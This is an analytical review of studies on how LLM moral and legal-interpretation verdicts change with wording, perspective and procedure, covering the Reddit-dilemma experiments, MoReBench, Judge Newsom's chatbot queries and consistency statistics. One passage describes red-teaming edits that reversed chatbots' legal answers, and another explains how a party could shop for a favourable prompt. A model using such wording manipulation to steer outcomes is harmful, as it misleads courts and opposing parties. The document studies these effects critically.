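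### Cues that backfire

Three of the six persuasive cues were meant to turn the model against the narrator. The most effective was citing other people's criticism, as in "Most people I talked to say I overreacted", which moved verdicts 4.3 percentage points towards blaming the narrator. Expressions of guilt and admissions of a pattern ("This isn't the first time I've reacted this way") also moved verdicts in that direction.

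The three cues meant to help the narrator worked less predictably. The most effective one accused the other party of having done this kind of thing before. Self-justification backfired. A sentence like "I don't think I did anything wrong here" raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 points. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's request for a cup of Earl Grey because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models said no one was at fault. When the post ended with a self-justification instead of his question about whether he was in the wrong, three of the four blamed him, and Claude called him "paternalistic".

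Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that models treat self-criticism as honest and self-defence as suspicious. The totals seem to support them. Cues meant to clear the narrator led to 1,404 flips towards blame and only 938 away from it, whereas a model that simply told users what they wanted to hear would have moved more verdicts away from blame. But most narrators started out blameless, so more verdicts could move towards blame than away from it, and even random changes could have produced some of this imbalance.

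### When is a changed verdict an error?

Several of these cues add evidence. If the neighbour with the camera has filmed other people's gardens before, a model that takes this into account is responding to relevant information. The same is true when the narrator admits to having behaved this way before. Friends' approval is also evidence, but weaker, because they have probably heard only one side.

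Self-justification is a harder case because it leaves the events unchanged but tells the reader something about the narrator's attitude. In one post, the edit that added it also deleted "I felt bad for blowing up", which removed a sign of remorse. Someone judging only the act should ignore this, but someone judging how the narrator treated another person may reasonably care whether the narrator regrets it. "Am I the asshole?" can be read either way, so a flipped verdict here does not show which reading the model adopted, if either.

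A first-person account may also contain evidence that a neutral retelling removes. A reader of "My neighbour's camera films my back garden" knows the complaint comes from an interested party, who may have left out that the neighbour asked permission. A third-person report of the same dispute seems to come from someone with no stake in it, so a reader may be more likely to believe it. A narrator's tone and choice of detail can also reveal something about them.

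If this defence is right, and the models discounted the narrator's story because the narrator had an interest in it, a neutral retelling should make them blame the narrator less. Instead, point-of-view edits produced 1,852 flips towards blaming the narrator and 1,254 away from it. That pattern fits better with models being lenient towards the person addressing them. The evidence is weak, though, because the count combines both edits and is subject to the same imbalance in the starting verdicts.

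The rewriting may have changed the stories in other ways. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that even a careful change of perspective can alter how deliberate an act seems. Two people checked 100 of the edited posts and agreed that all of them kept the central conflict, but one noted unintended changes in 19 and the other in 8.

A changed verdict seems warranted when someone can name the fact or evidence that differs between the two versions and explain why it favours the new verdict. By this test, the admission of past behaviour justifies a changed verdict and the breakfast doesn't. For many cases in between, including most of the point-of-view flips, the experiment can't show whether the model made a mistake.

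### Changes that also move people

One could instead take human judgment as the standard and test whether models respond to the same changes people do. Sauter and Schirmer chose their variations for this purpose. In one of their dilemmas, a gang has taken a group of hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. One variation adds that killing him could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes, another adds the hostages' terrified screams, and a third makes the hostages your family.

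Nearly all of the 22 models shifted towards breaking the rule, as people did, and by similar amounts. The table gives the average shift in percentage points. "Closed" models are those from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| | Benefits spelled out | Suffering made vivid | Family, not strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8.3 | 10.5 | 12.2 |
| Closed models | 9.1 | 7.7 | 6.3 |
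| Open models | 11.1 | 5.8 | 4.8 |

The factors rank in the opposite order for people and models. Family shifted people's verdicts most, while an explicit statement of the benefits shifted those of both groups of models most. The rows are only roughly comparable, because the human figures come from 20 dilemmas and the model figures from 108. The instructions also told participants to follow their first intuition, which may have strengthened the effect of family and suffering. People also started from a higher baseline, choosing the rule-breaking action 57% of the time before any variation, compared with 31% for the closed models.

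Similar averages can also hide differences in which dilemmas change people's and models' judgments. Sauter and Schirmer checked whether the dilemmas where people's judgments shifted most were also the ones where each model's shifted most. The correlations across the three variations were 0.03 to 0.11 for GPT-5.1, which is almost no relation, and 0.28 to 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. With only 20 dilemmas, a correlation below about 0.45 could easily arise by chance, so the study shows agreement on the general direction of the shifts but little about individual cases. However, when a dilemma contained an explicit command, such as a military order to stand down while civilians are in danger, the variations changed people's judgments a great deal and the models' hardly at all.

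Sauter and Schirmer also did not test whether adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length would change the models' answers. However, the shifts were consistent in direction, which makes it unlikely that extra text alone caused them.

Even close agreement with people would not show whether a shift is warranted, because that depends on which moral theory is right. Sauter and Schirmer leave the question open, but suggest that the right degree of sensitivity depends on the use, and that a legal system should be less sensitive than a personal assistant. They could raise or lower the sensitivity of Llama 3.1 8B by altering its hidden state, though this lowered its scores on general benchmarks by 1 to 3 points. A developer may therefore be able to set a model's sensitivity, but would still need a moral argument for the level chosen.

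### The same story under another procedure

A changed verdict is harder to defend when the story stays the same and only the judging procedure changes. In their main experiment, van Nuenen and Sachdeva put the instructions and the story in one message and asked for the verdict first and the explanation second. They also tried three other procedures on 1,200 texts, for a total of 14,400 evaluations. In one, the model gave its explanation before its verdict. In another, the instructions were in the system message. In the third, the model received only the story and replied with free-form advice, which a second model converted into a verdict.

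The table shows the percentage of verdicts under each procedure that differed from those under the verdict-first procedure. It covers the 100 texts in the sample that Gemini had not edited, so differences of about ten points between models may be due to chance.

| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen2.5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation first | 21 | 13 | 27 | 30 | 22.8 |
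| Instructions in system message | 39 | 11 | 19 | 21 | 22.5 |
| Free-form advice | 47 | 53 | 51 | 69 | 55.0 |

GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model when asked the same thing again, yet it changed 39% of its verdicts when the instructions moved to the system message. The move may not be the only cause, because the system-message prompt also defined the labels more briefly.

Two summary figures for the full 1,200 texts are easy to misread. Verdicts from structured procedures, which impose a list of labels, agreed 67.6% of the time. The paper does not name the pair behind this figure, but it is probably explanation-first and system-message, the only structured ones among the three new procedures. Verdicts matched across "all three" procedures in just 35.7% of cases, but the third procedure in that comparison is free-form advice. Across the three structured procedures, which include verdict-first,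 each model gave the same verdict every time on 59% to 68% of the texts.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the choice of procedure matters more than anything else they varied. That may be true for free-form advice. For the structured procedures, the comparison is unfair because the 1,200 texts are split equally among four verdicts, so they include a much larger share of easily flipped verdicts than the full collection of posts. Even so, the two structured changes flipped about 23% of verdicts, slightly less than the share that the point-of-view edits flipped in the full collection.

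The 55% flip rate for free-form advice depends on how well a second model labelled the advice. The paper names this model as GPT-4.1 mini in one place and Gemini in another. Two people labelled a sample with extra ambiguous answers and chose the same verdict, out of five, for 66.1% of the answers in it. The labelling model agreed with one person on 47.5% of answers and with the other on 55.9%, so some of the flips must come from the labelling. The two people agreed on whether an answer placed any fault on the narrator 88.7% of the time, and the labelling model also did well on that simpler question.

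The free-form answers were far more lenient on that question. Verdicts that put the fault on the narrator alone fell from 38.2% under the verdict-first procedure to 9.2%. Across all 1,200 texts, models giving free-form advice cleared 775 narrators they had blamed under the verdict-first procedure, and blamed only 100 they had cleared. Models also withheld judgment in 21% of free-form answers, compared with 2% or less under the two new structured procedures. That figure is probably too high, since the labelling model assigned "no verdict" about twice as often as the people did. Still, someone who pastes a story into a chat window will usually get a reply closer to free-form advice than to a forced label, so a study that imposes labels may make a model look much stricter than its users find it.

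Reasoning made little difference to how consistent a model's verdicts were across the three structured procedures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three on 69.2% of the texts with extended thinking and on 67.8% without it. For DeepSeek, the figures were 61.3% for the reasoning model R1 and 58.6% for V3. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 78.4%, but the study had no non-reasoning version for comparison. When reasoning models re-checked a conclusion, their verdicts tended to be less stable, presumably because difficult cases cause both.

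### Do low scores mean poor moral reasoning?

If models' answers change with the procedure, a low score under one procedure may underestimate what they can do. This is the main issue in a dispute about MoReBench, a benchmark that Chiu and colleagues published in 2025. It contains 1,000 dilemmas, each with a rubric of weighted criteria that professional philosophers wrote. A model writes an open-ended analysis of each dilemma, and an LLM judge decides whether the analysis meets each criterion. Strong models typically scored between 60% and 75%.

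Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the low scores come largely from how the benchmark elicited the answers and how the philosophers wrote the rubrics. A model writing an open-ended answer has to select and organise its material, so leaving out a point does not prove that the model failed to see it. They therefore had models write rubrics, as the philosophers had done. On 100 cases, the judge found 83.6% of the content of the philosophers' rubrics in Gemini 2.5 Pro's, 88.0% in GPT-5.4's and 89.0% in Claude Opus 4.6's. The same models' open-ended answers had scored 68% to 72%.

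This is good evidence that open-ended answers leave out considerations that the models can produce on request. It is less clear whether the 83–89% coverage reflects good moral reasoning, because very small models did about as well. Mistral 7B covered 85.7% of the philosophers' content, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its open-ended answers scored only 54.1%. Zhu and Lazar interpret this to mean that small models can identify nearly as many moral considerations as the strongest ones, but the judge may instead have accepted vague criteria too easily. A separate program that scores similarity of meaning found close matches for only 53.5% of the philosophers' points. It misses some matches in different words, so the true coverage may lie between that figure and the judge's.

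The philosophers' rubrics had gaps as well. On 100 cases chosen to favour the philosophers, the models' rubrics contained 2.26 times as many unique points as the philosophers' did. Most of the extra points were general advice about reasoning, such as connecting the argument to the conclusion or separating facts from assumptions. The two sides had about the same number of unique points on consequences, harms and benefits. In a case about whether a music journalist should write a retrospective on a band whose singer faces allegations of misconduct, only the philosophers noted that the other members might be blameless, while only GPT-5.4's rubric included the journalist's lifelong love of the band as a possible source of bias.

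Some of the philosophers' criteria were also hard to meet because of their wording. One asked whether the answer "honestly" assessed if a small dormitory room was "suitable and humane" for a German shepherd. The judge failed GPT-5.4's answer on this criterion but passed the same answer on a model-written one about whether dorm life would suit the dog. Under MoReBench's instructions, criteria should be ones that most good answers would meet. GPT-5.4 classified 44% of the philosophers' criteria as breaking this rule and proposed new wording, which Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed. With the new wording, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

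Broader criteria are easier to satisfy, so the rise in scores is unsurprising. One original criterion required the answer to mention the bad precedent of habitually ignoring a therapist's advice. Its replacement required only a discussion of the therapist's recommendation and the user's reasons for hesitating. After the rewrite, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0, above Claude Sonnet 4 at 84.2 and close to GPT-5.4 at 89.9. The rewritten benchmark therefore no longer separates strong models from weak ones, and the rewriting may have removed some specific insights along with the bad wording.

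Zhu and Lazar limit their claim to structured dilemmas and explicit analysis. They accept that a model can write a good rubric and still be swayed by irrelevant framing, so their result does not conflict with the changed verdicts on Reddit posts. The rubrics also can't test whether a recommendation follows from the preceding considerations. Nobody has scored human experts' open-ended analyses against the original rubrics, so we don't know how a model's 70% compares with what a philosopher would score.

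## How wording changes legal interpretation

In 2024, US federal appeals judge Kevin Newsom twice asked chatbots what the words of a legal text meant. American judges often interpret contracts and statutes by their ordinary meaning, and have usually looked for it in dictionaries and their own sense of the language. *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* (Waldon, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) lists judges in Colombia, India and Pakistan who have also used chatbots to interpret the law.

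In the first of Newsom's cases, Snell v. United Specialty Insurance, a homeowner sued a landscaper over a ground-level trampoline the landscaper had installed in the back garden. The landscaper's insurance covered "landscaping" but didn't define it. One dictionary limited the word to natural features, which would exclude walkways and accent lights. Another required an aesthetic purpose, which would exclude regrading a yard. Newsom thought all of these were landscaping. *Beyond Words* (Scher, 2025) recounts that he then asked ChatGPT "as a lark", and that its definition included both aesthetic and practical changes to land, which matched his intuition. The answer didn't affect the outcome, because the landscaper had said in his insurance application that his work didn't include playground equipment.

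The second case, United States v. Deleon, concerned a robber who had pointed a gun at a cashier. Federal guidelines call for a longer sentence if a robber "physically restrained" someone. Newsom asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for the ordinary meaning of the phrase, ten times each. The definitions varied slightly in wording but consistently required bodily contact or a physical device, and he concluded that they shared a "common core". Taken literally, that core excludes a cashier held at gunpoint. But the court held that the robber had physically restrained the cashier, and Newsom agreed, so he did not treat the models' definitions as decisive. Repeating one question ten times shows how much the answers vary when the wording stays the same, but not whether a differently worded question would have produced a different core.

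### The case for asking a model

Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman, law professors at Alabama and Pennsylvania, had already argued for the practice in *Generative Interpretation* (2023). Judges who rely on intuition tend to overestimate how many people read a text as they do, which psychologists call false consensus bias. In one of the article's examples, a fertiliser company's burglary insurance required visible marks of a break-in, and the insurer refused to pay because the burglars had left tyre marks but no tool marks. A judge's own reaction is weak evidence of how an ordinary buyer would have understood that policy.

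A survey would be better evidence, but it takes time and can cost thousands of dollars, so no court could run one for every disputed word. Dictionaries are cheap, but a judge can pick the one with the convenient definition. Asking a model costs almost nothing, so a party who can't afford a survey can use one, and anyone can repeat the question. Arbel and Hoffman claim only that models are harder to misuse than the alternatives, not that they are always right.

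Newsom also argued that models should be able to predict how ordinary people use words, because their training data ranges from novels and dissertations to gossip and comment threads. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) offers some support from judgments about negligence. The models' judgments, like laypeople's, depended more on what others usually do than on whether a precaution is economically efficient. A model that only repeated legal doctrine would have given more weight to efficiency.

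The best evidence for the proposal came later, from *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026), which hid a negotiated term in a real contract and asked readers to predict it from the rest. The hidden term provided a ground truth, addressing the objection in *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026) that nobody can check whether a model's interpretation is correct because legal meaning has no accessible ground truth. Laypeople were right about half the time, twice the rate expected by chance, experienced lawyers 59% of the time, and models 88%. Altering other terms changed the models' predictions, and withholding the contract made them less accurate. Different models with different prompts kept giving the same answer.

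This shows that models can infer a lot from a contract, including terms the parties left unstated. But the parties had agreed on every hidden term, whereas courts see terms that the parties dispute. The models' accuracy also fell to about 60% when the parties had chosen an unusual term, though this was still better than any human group. A question about one word in an insurance policy also gives a model much less context than a whole contract does.

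### Nine forms of one question

In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary-meaning questions directly, using 138 short insurance disputes from an earlier study of human readers. In one, a policy covers "car accessories (while in or on the car)" and an accident damages the driver's GPS device. The researchers asked about each dispute in nine forms, shown here for the landscaper, whom they call John. A verdict is outlying if it differs from the majority of the same model's nine verdicts on a dispute.

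| Question | Answer that means "covered" | Share of all outlying verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Is John covered, yes or no? | Yes | 3% |
| Is John covered, no or yes? | Yes | 5% |
| Is John not covered? | No | 8% |
| Do you agree that "John is covered"? | Yes | 8% |
| Do you agree that "John is not covered"? | No | 17% |
| Do you disagree that "John is covered"? | No | 21% |
| Do you disagree that "John is not covered"? | Yes | 15% |
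| A. John is covered. B. John is not covered. | A | 14% |
| A. John is not covered. B. John is covered. | B | 8% |

The 15 models were GPT-4, from 2023, and 14 open models, mostly small ones from 2024. Purushothama and colleagues compared the probabilities that each model assigned to "yes" and "no" as the first word of its reply, and took the likelier one as its verdict. Because they did not sample written answers, random sampling can't explain the changes, although it can in many of the moral experiments. They also checked the method by reading all 1,242 replies from one version of Llama 70B, and their reading matched the first-word verdict in 1,217 of them.

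Each of the 15 models judged 138 disputes, making 2,070 pairs of model and dispute. In 2,061 of them, the model gave one verdict on at least one of the nine forms and the opposite verdict on another. Six models hardly responded to the facts. On the plain yes-or-no form, each gave the same verdict for at least 127 of the 138 disputes, and three of the six did so for all 138.

For the earlier study, 1,338 native English speakers in the United States had judged the same disputes, about 30 people for each. GPT-4 matched their judgments most closely. Its answers to the plain form explained 60% of the variation in how many people said "covered" and predicted the human majority in 83% of disputes, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". The 83% is somewhat inflated, because Purushothama and colleagues selected the best of the nine forms and set the cutoff between the two verdicts using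 the same human answers.

In a 2025 study of disputes from decided American cases, Eric Martínez found that GPT-4 agreed with the lay majority 78% of the time, and 83% of the time when that majority was clear. He concluded that models can track what laypeople think at least as well as courts do. Purushothama and colleagues think a tool that is wrong in one case out of six defeats its purpose. That is nearly the same error rate as in Martínez's clear cases, but he compares the model with judges, who also make mistakes about what laypeople think. His comparison seems fairer, provided that somebody chooses the question before seeing the answer. Otherwise, the 83% describes only one of nine possible questions.

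GPT-4's score may also be too low, because people and models answered slightly different questions. The survey asked people whether the policy covered the claim, while the prompt asked models to consider "just how" ordinary speakers would understand one named term. The researchers illustrate how far GPT-4's answers can differ from people's with a policy that covers damage from a flow of water from an "internal source". An artist fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Only 17% of people said the policy covered this, while GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered". The prompt named "internal source" as the term to consider, and a bathtub is an internal source. The obvious objection to the claim is that paint isn't water, so GPT-4 may have correctly answered a narrower question than the one people saw.

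### How strict is the test?

Few readers would give the same verdict on all nine forms of a dispute. A model that answered at random would do so in about one dispute out of 256. A model that always answered "yes" and always chose option A would split five to four on every dispute, because those answers favor one side in five of the forms and the other side in four. This table counts disputes by how many of the nine forms received the majority verdict.

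| Forms that gave the majority verdict | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 | 9 | 57 | 63 | 5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, instruction-tuned | 25 | 33 | 78 | 2 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instruction-tuned | 129 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin tosses (expected) | 68 | 45 | 19 | 5 | 1 |

GPT-4 gave the same verdict in at least seven of the nine forms for 125 of the 138 disputes, compared with about 25 expected from coin tosses. Its verdict on a dispute was usually stable, changing in only one or two forms. The smallest Llama model's results look almost exactly like those of a model that ignores the dispute and always gives the same answer. The headline figure of 2,061 out of 2,070 barely distinguishes between these two models.

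Some forms of the question are also hard for people. Purushothama and colleagues concede this about "Do you disagree that 'John is not covered'?", the form that shifted GPT-4's probabilities most. Human respondents answered only one form, so we don't know how often they would have contradicted themselves. But difficult wording doesn't fully explain the models' inconsistency. Without the four forms that produced the most outlying verdicts, models were still unanimous only 33% of the time, and one of those four was a plain choice between A and B. The pattern resembles the biases towards labels, positions and particular words that researchers found in models' answers to moral dilemmas.

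Most of the models had little training beyond pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. Seven had only pretraining, and seven others had also been trained to follow instructions. They therefore don't represent current chatbots well, but Purushothama and colleagues chose them deliberately because Newsom's argument relies on the breadth of the pretraining text. On the plain form, Llama 8B's answer was "covered" in 80 disputes before instruction tuning and in none after. For Gemma 7B, the number rose from 39 to 131. Both versions of each model were pretrained on the same text, so their verdicts can't simply reflect how that text uses words.

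### Newer models

Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider repeated the experiment in 2026 with GPT-5, using fewer forms and new human judgments. According to Purushothama and colleagues, GPT-5 was relatively robust to rewording when it reasoned before answering, but still didn't match people's judgments well. *Speaking of Language* (2026), an overview of this research, reports that leading commercial models are less sensitive to wording than smaller ones but still give some implausible answers when they have to say yes or no. So the instability that dominated the first experiment is partly a fault of older and smaller models. The remaining errors are harder to notice, because a judge who rewords the question and gets the same wrong answer will probably trust it more.

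GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and later models may not all be as robust. *Beyond Expert Benchmarks* reworded the scenarios in a set of legal test questions, first in the voice of a calm layperson and then in that of a distressed one. The rewording had little effect on at least one of the three frontier models and a significant effect on at least one other, and the effects also varied by area of law. Reasoning doesn't always make answers stable either. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme gave commercial reasoning models summaries of court cases and asked who should win, and the answers sometimes differed when they repeated an identical prompt. Deciding a case is harder than interpreting one term, since a case can raise several issues at once.

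Models may also share a bias that no rewording will expose. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared people's and models' answers to 25 questions about what is reasonable. The answers were broadly similar, but the models' answers varied less and leaned more towards governments and corporations. The two sets of answers differed systematically in direction on 19 questions, though the difference was extreme on only four. Even a modest lean towards corporations matters if a court uses a model to settle a dispute between a policyholder and an insurer.

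### Paraphrases and small edits

Jonathan Choi, a law professor, tested how wording affects models' answers to the five contract disputes in Arbel and Hoffman's *Generative Interpretation*. Arbel and Hoffman had tried 20 machine-written paraphrases, and Choi had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 for each dispute. He asked models to rate their confidence from 0 for "no" to 100 for "yes", then averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. A model that gives a 70% probability to "90" and 30% to "20" scores 69. Scher reports that GPT-4o was completely confident of one answer under some wordings and of the opposite answer under others.

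A model's scores can vary widely without changing its verdict. If they range from 60 to 95, the model still favours "yes" throughout. The extreme scores show that reversals happen, but not how often, because 2,000 attempts will produce even rare ones. Some of the paraphrases also changed the text considerably, as Purushothama and colleagues point out, so part of the spread may come from small changes in meaning.

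Choi also compared eight models with one another. Their agreement was close to zero, at 0.051, compared with 0.285 in a survey of 1,007 people. Arbel and Hoffman found that different models recover the same missing term, but the difference in tasks probably explains much of this apparent conflict. A whole contract narrows down what a missing term can be, while a borderline question about one word leaves more room for each model's tendencies to affect the answer. In Huang's moral experiments, wording had its largest effect where a model's answer was close to neutral. If the same is true of legal questions, good average consistency won't reassure a judge much, because judges turn to chatbots for close questions that dictionaries haven't settled.

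Waldon and colleagues used red-teaming, a deliberate search for failures, to reverse chatbots' answers to Newsom's two questions. They made small edits tailored to each question until chatbots supported the opposite reading. Some edits were so slight that a judge could make them by accident, and an interested party would need little skill to do the same on purpose. However, two questions are too few to estimate how often this would happen in practice, and an adversarial search exaggerates how fragile a model is in ordinary use.

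Waldon and colleagues also dispute that a chatbot's answers show how people use words. Its training data also includes texts about language, such as dictionaries and online debates about definitions, and it may simply repeat those. If so, Newsom was consulting an uncredited mixture of dictionaries in Snell, after he had already found dictionaries unhelpful.

### Eight appeals

The studies above use surveys or other models for comparison, but Scher used court decisions. He took eight cases that the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, decided between 2023 and early 2025, in which the outcome depended on whether a text was ambiguous. For each case, he gave GPT-4 Turbo 100 paraphrases of the legal question and computed its confidence using Choi's method. An average near 0 or 100 counted as "not ambiguous" and one in the middle as "ambiguous". According to his results table, the model's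 answer matched the majority's in four of the eight cases, the average expected from coin tosses.

Averages are a poor way to detect ambiguity. In a case about whether Amazon had to pay workers for time spent in security queues, the model's average score was 66, so Scher counted it as matching the court's view that the statute was ambiguous. But the scores clustered around 0, 50 and 100, which means that many wordings produced confident answers that contradicted each other. The scores were similarly scattered on whether airport screeners are law enforcement officers, a question the court thought the statute clearly answered. In a case about an improperly appointed official, by contrast, every paraphrase scored at least 99.79.

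One of the four agreements is also misleading. The case concerned whether heirs owe estate tax on property they "receive, or have on the date of the decedent's death". The majority held that the date applies only to "have", while GPT-4 Turbo confidently applied it to both verbs. Scher's method records a match because neither the majority nor the model treated the text as ambiguous, although they read it in opposite ways.

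Other comparisons are unfair to the model. The court interpreted "charged with" in an extradition treaty by looking at the rest of the treaty and at similar ones, while the model's prompt contained only the phrase and the kind of document. Missing legal context is a separate problem from wording. In a crop insurance case, the court deferred to a government agency's reading of "farming activity", a step that knowledge of ordinary English could not reproduce. Because the study covers eight cases and one older model, it is better evidence that sensitivity to wording varies from case to case than it is of how accurate models are.

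### Choosing a prompt for its answer

Suppose a housing association bans "surveillance equipment" and sues a resident over a doorbell camera. The resident's lawyer asks a model whether an ordinary person would call the camera surveillance equipment, wording the question nine different ways. The model answers yes seven times and no twice. The lawyer submits one of the two noes, and the court can't tell from it that the other eight answers exist. The association's lawyer could do the same with a yes. Each attempt costs a few cents and takes seconds, whereas a second survey is expensive and there are only so many dictionaries to consult.

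Requiring the same verdict under every form is not too strict a test here, because a party could choose the form that favors it. GPT-4 gave each verdict under at least one of the nine forms in 133 of the 138 insurance disputes (96%), so either side in those disputes could have found a prompt to support it. A judge might be suspicious of a prompt with a double negative, but probably not of one that lists two options as A and B. A party could also try other forms, or change the description of the facts, the term it names, or the model.

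A judge can choose a prompt for its result without meaning to. This happens when the judge rewords a question after a strange answer and stops after a sensible one, even if each rewording seemed like an improvement at the time. Judge Newsom stated his questions in his opinions, so others can repeat and vary them.

Waldon and colleagues recommend that judges use open models, record the settings, try several models and prompts, verify specific claims independently and involve experts. They would prefer that judges not ask chatbots what words mean at all, and suggest asking instead for arguments the judge may have overlooked. There is then less to gain from a slanted prompt, because the judge still has to decide whether the arguments are sound.

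Miller (2025), in *Extraordinary Meaning*, suggests generating many definitions of a term and sorting them into categories to see what they have in common. Engel and McAdams, in *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms*, ran each prompt 100 times on GPT-3.5 and reported the whole distribution of answers. Both methods improve on a single answer, but repetition alone doesn't help if the wording favours one side.

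Kruse (2026) proposes an "Ordinary Meaning Bot" whose prompt users can't change. It has GPT-4o play many different survey respondents, and its answers about what counts as a "vehicle" did not differ significantly from those of 2,835 real people. The survey dates from 2020, so GPT-4o may have seen the results in training, and success with one well-studied word is limited evidence about others. Locking the prompt stops the parties from trying different wordings until they get the answer they want, but any slant in the prompt would affect every case.

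Arbel and Hoffman suggest that the parties to a contract agree on a model in advance, in a "Choice of Model" clause. They would treat the model's predictions as ordinary evidence, which the other side can contest. A clause that named only a model would leave the prompt's wording open, and GPT-4's verdicts on the insurance disputes show how much that wording can matter. Scher argues that a judge who relies on a chatbot may be breaking the existing ban on ex parte communications, which are contacts about a case that exclude at least one party. If he is right, secret prompting would already be a matter of judicial ethics, even without a new rule for AI.

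A record of the final prompt and its settings would let the other side repeat the query, but it would not show earlier attempts. To expose prompt shopping, a disclosure rule would have to cover every prompt that a party or judge tried. Alternatively, the parties could agree on a set of wordings before anyone runs them and report all the answers, though they would then have to decide how to combine those answers.

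## Estimating a judgment from many prompts instead of one

People who agree on a set of prompt wordings in advance must still decide how to combine the answers. Researchers who measure moral judgments have the same problem. One approach treats each reply as one sample from the range of possible replies and estimates the model's judgment from many samples, much as a pollster estimates public opinion from many respondents.

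### Collecting the answers

A researcher who wants to know whether a model thinks the neighbour's camera is wrong can start by sending the identical prompt perhaps twenty times, in separate conversations, to measure how much the answers vary by chance. The researcher then counterbalances the order, putting "yes" first in half the prompts and "no" first in the other half, and swaps any labels in the same way, so that a preference for the first option or for the letter A cancels out. After that, the researcher writes several variants of the prompt and checks that none adds a fact.

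Counterbalancing shows whether an answer changed between versions of a prompt, but not which version gave the right answer. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) gave models a moral questionnaire twice, once with 1 as the lowest point on the scale and once with 1 as the highest. The two sets of scores could differ, and nothing indicated which was closer to a model's real profile, so the study reports their midpoint. It does this only for models that engaged with the questionnaire in both versions, since averaging a real answer with a meaningless one would be uninformative.

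Refusals and conditional answers need their own category. GPT-4o answered yes to the original trolley prompt in 14% of all replies, but in 45% of the replies that contained a verdict. Neither figure is much use without also reporting that 69% of replies contained no verdict. Huang recommends that a deployed system escalate such cases instead of forcing a choice.

### Measuring stability

The simplest measure is the flip rate:

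flip rate = cases whose verdict changes ÷ all cases

If a rewording changes the verdict in 12 of 100 disputes, the flip rate is 12%, but some of those verdicts would have changed without the rewording. A model that says yes with probability p gives different answers on two identical runs with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 18% when p is 0.9 and 50% when p is 0.5. Sauter and Schirmer reduce this problem by estimating p from 60 answers and counting a flip only when the estimate crosses 0.5. This counts a move from 0.51 to 0.49 but not one from 0.95 to 0.55, so they also define a measure of how many cases lie close to 0.5.

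Normalised entropy measures how evenly a model's answers to one case are spread over the possible verdicts:

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ ÷ log K

Here pₖ is the share of answers that give verdict k, and K is the number of possible verdicts. H is 0 if the answer never varies and 1 if all verdicts are equally common. Eight yeses and two noes give an H of 0.72. With five possible verdicts, as in the Reddit study, the same eight-to-two split gives only 0.31, so scores from formats with different numbers of options aren't directly comparable. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, a model's self-consistency predicted how often its verdicts flipped, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.71.

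Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two sets of verdicts, after allowing for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the chance agreement. Suppose a model calls 90 of 100 acts wrong under each of two wordings, and the verdicts match in 84 cases. Unrelated verdicts with those proportions would match in 82 cases on average (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82), so kappa is only 0.11. Kappa was 0.985 for the two judge models that Huang used to classify free-text answers.

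Because easy cases can make almost any model look unbiased, a low flip rate doesn't prove that wording has no effect. Huang separates the two explanations with a simple formula for the probability of choosing a course of action under two opposite wordings:

p± = σ((θ ± m) ÷ s)

In this formula, θ is the model's stance on a scale from −1 to +1, m is how strongly the wording pushes the answer, s is how gradually the answer changes with the stance, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If m = 0.3 and s = 0.2, the two wordings give probabilities of 82% and 18% for a model with a neutral stance. For a model with a stance of 0.8, they give more than 99% and 92%, so the same push changes the probability much less.

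Two of the models Huang tested looked almost unbiased, but for different reasons. GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning off was close to neutral on 17 of 18 dilemmas, where a push would have been easy to see, and its estimated push was about zero. Gemini 3 Flash was close to neutral on only three, and the fit suggests that its firm stances on the others hid large pushes.

### Averaging over question forms

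The best-known estimator comes from *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023), which surveyed 28 models on 1,367 scenarios. In one scenario, a terminally ill mother asks for help to end her life, and the model must choose between assisting and refusing. *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (Shi and Scherrer, 2024) lists the three question templates. One asks for A or B, one asks the model to repeat the chosen action exactly, and one asks whether it would prefer the first action over the second, yes or no. Each template is used with the actions in both orders, making six question forms.

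For ambiguous scenarios the researchers collected ten answers per form. They worked out the share pᵢ that chose a given action under each form, then averaged:

estimate = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₆) ÷ 6

Scherrer and colleagues chose to weight all forms of the question equally. Ideally the weights would reflect how often people use each form, but that is hard to establish, and the researchers acknowledge that different weights can lead to different conclusions. They also excluded invalid answers and entered 0.5 for any form that produced no valid answer, so a model that refused every time would get the same score as one that was evenly split between the two options. Where models declined to answer, the researchers instructed them not to decline, which removed most of the abstention before anyone could measure it.

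An estimate of 50% can arise in two ways. A model may split its answers about evenly under every question form, which suggests that it has no strong preference. Or it may give nearly the same answer every time under one form and the opposite answer under another, as a model that always picks the first option would. Scherrer and colleagues distinguish the two cases by measuring entropy within each form and consistency between forms. Several small OpenAI models of the time had low entropy within each form but were inconsistent between forms, even on scenarios as clear as whether to stop for a pedestrian.

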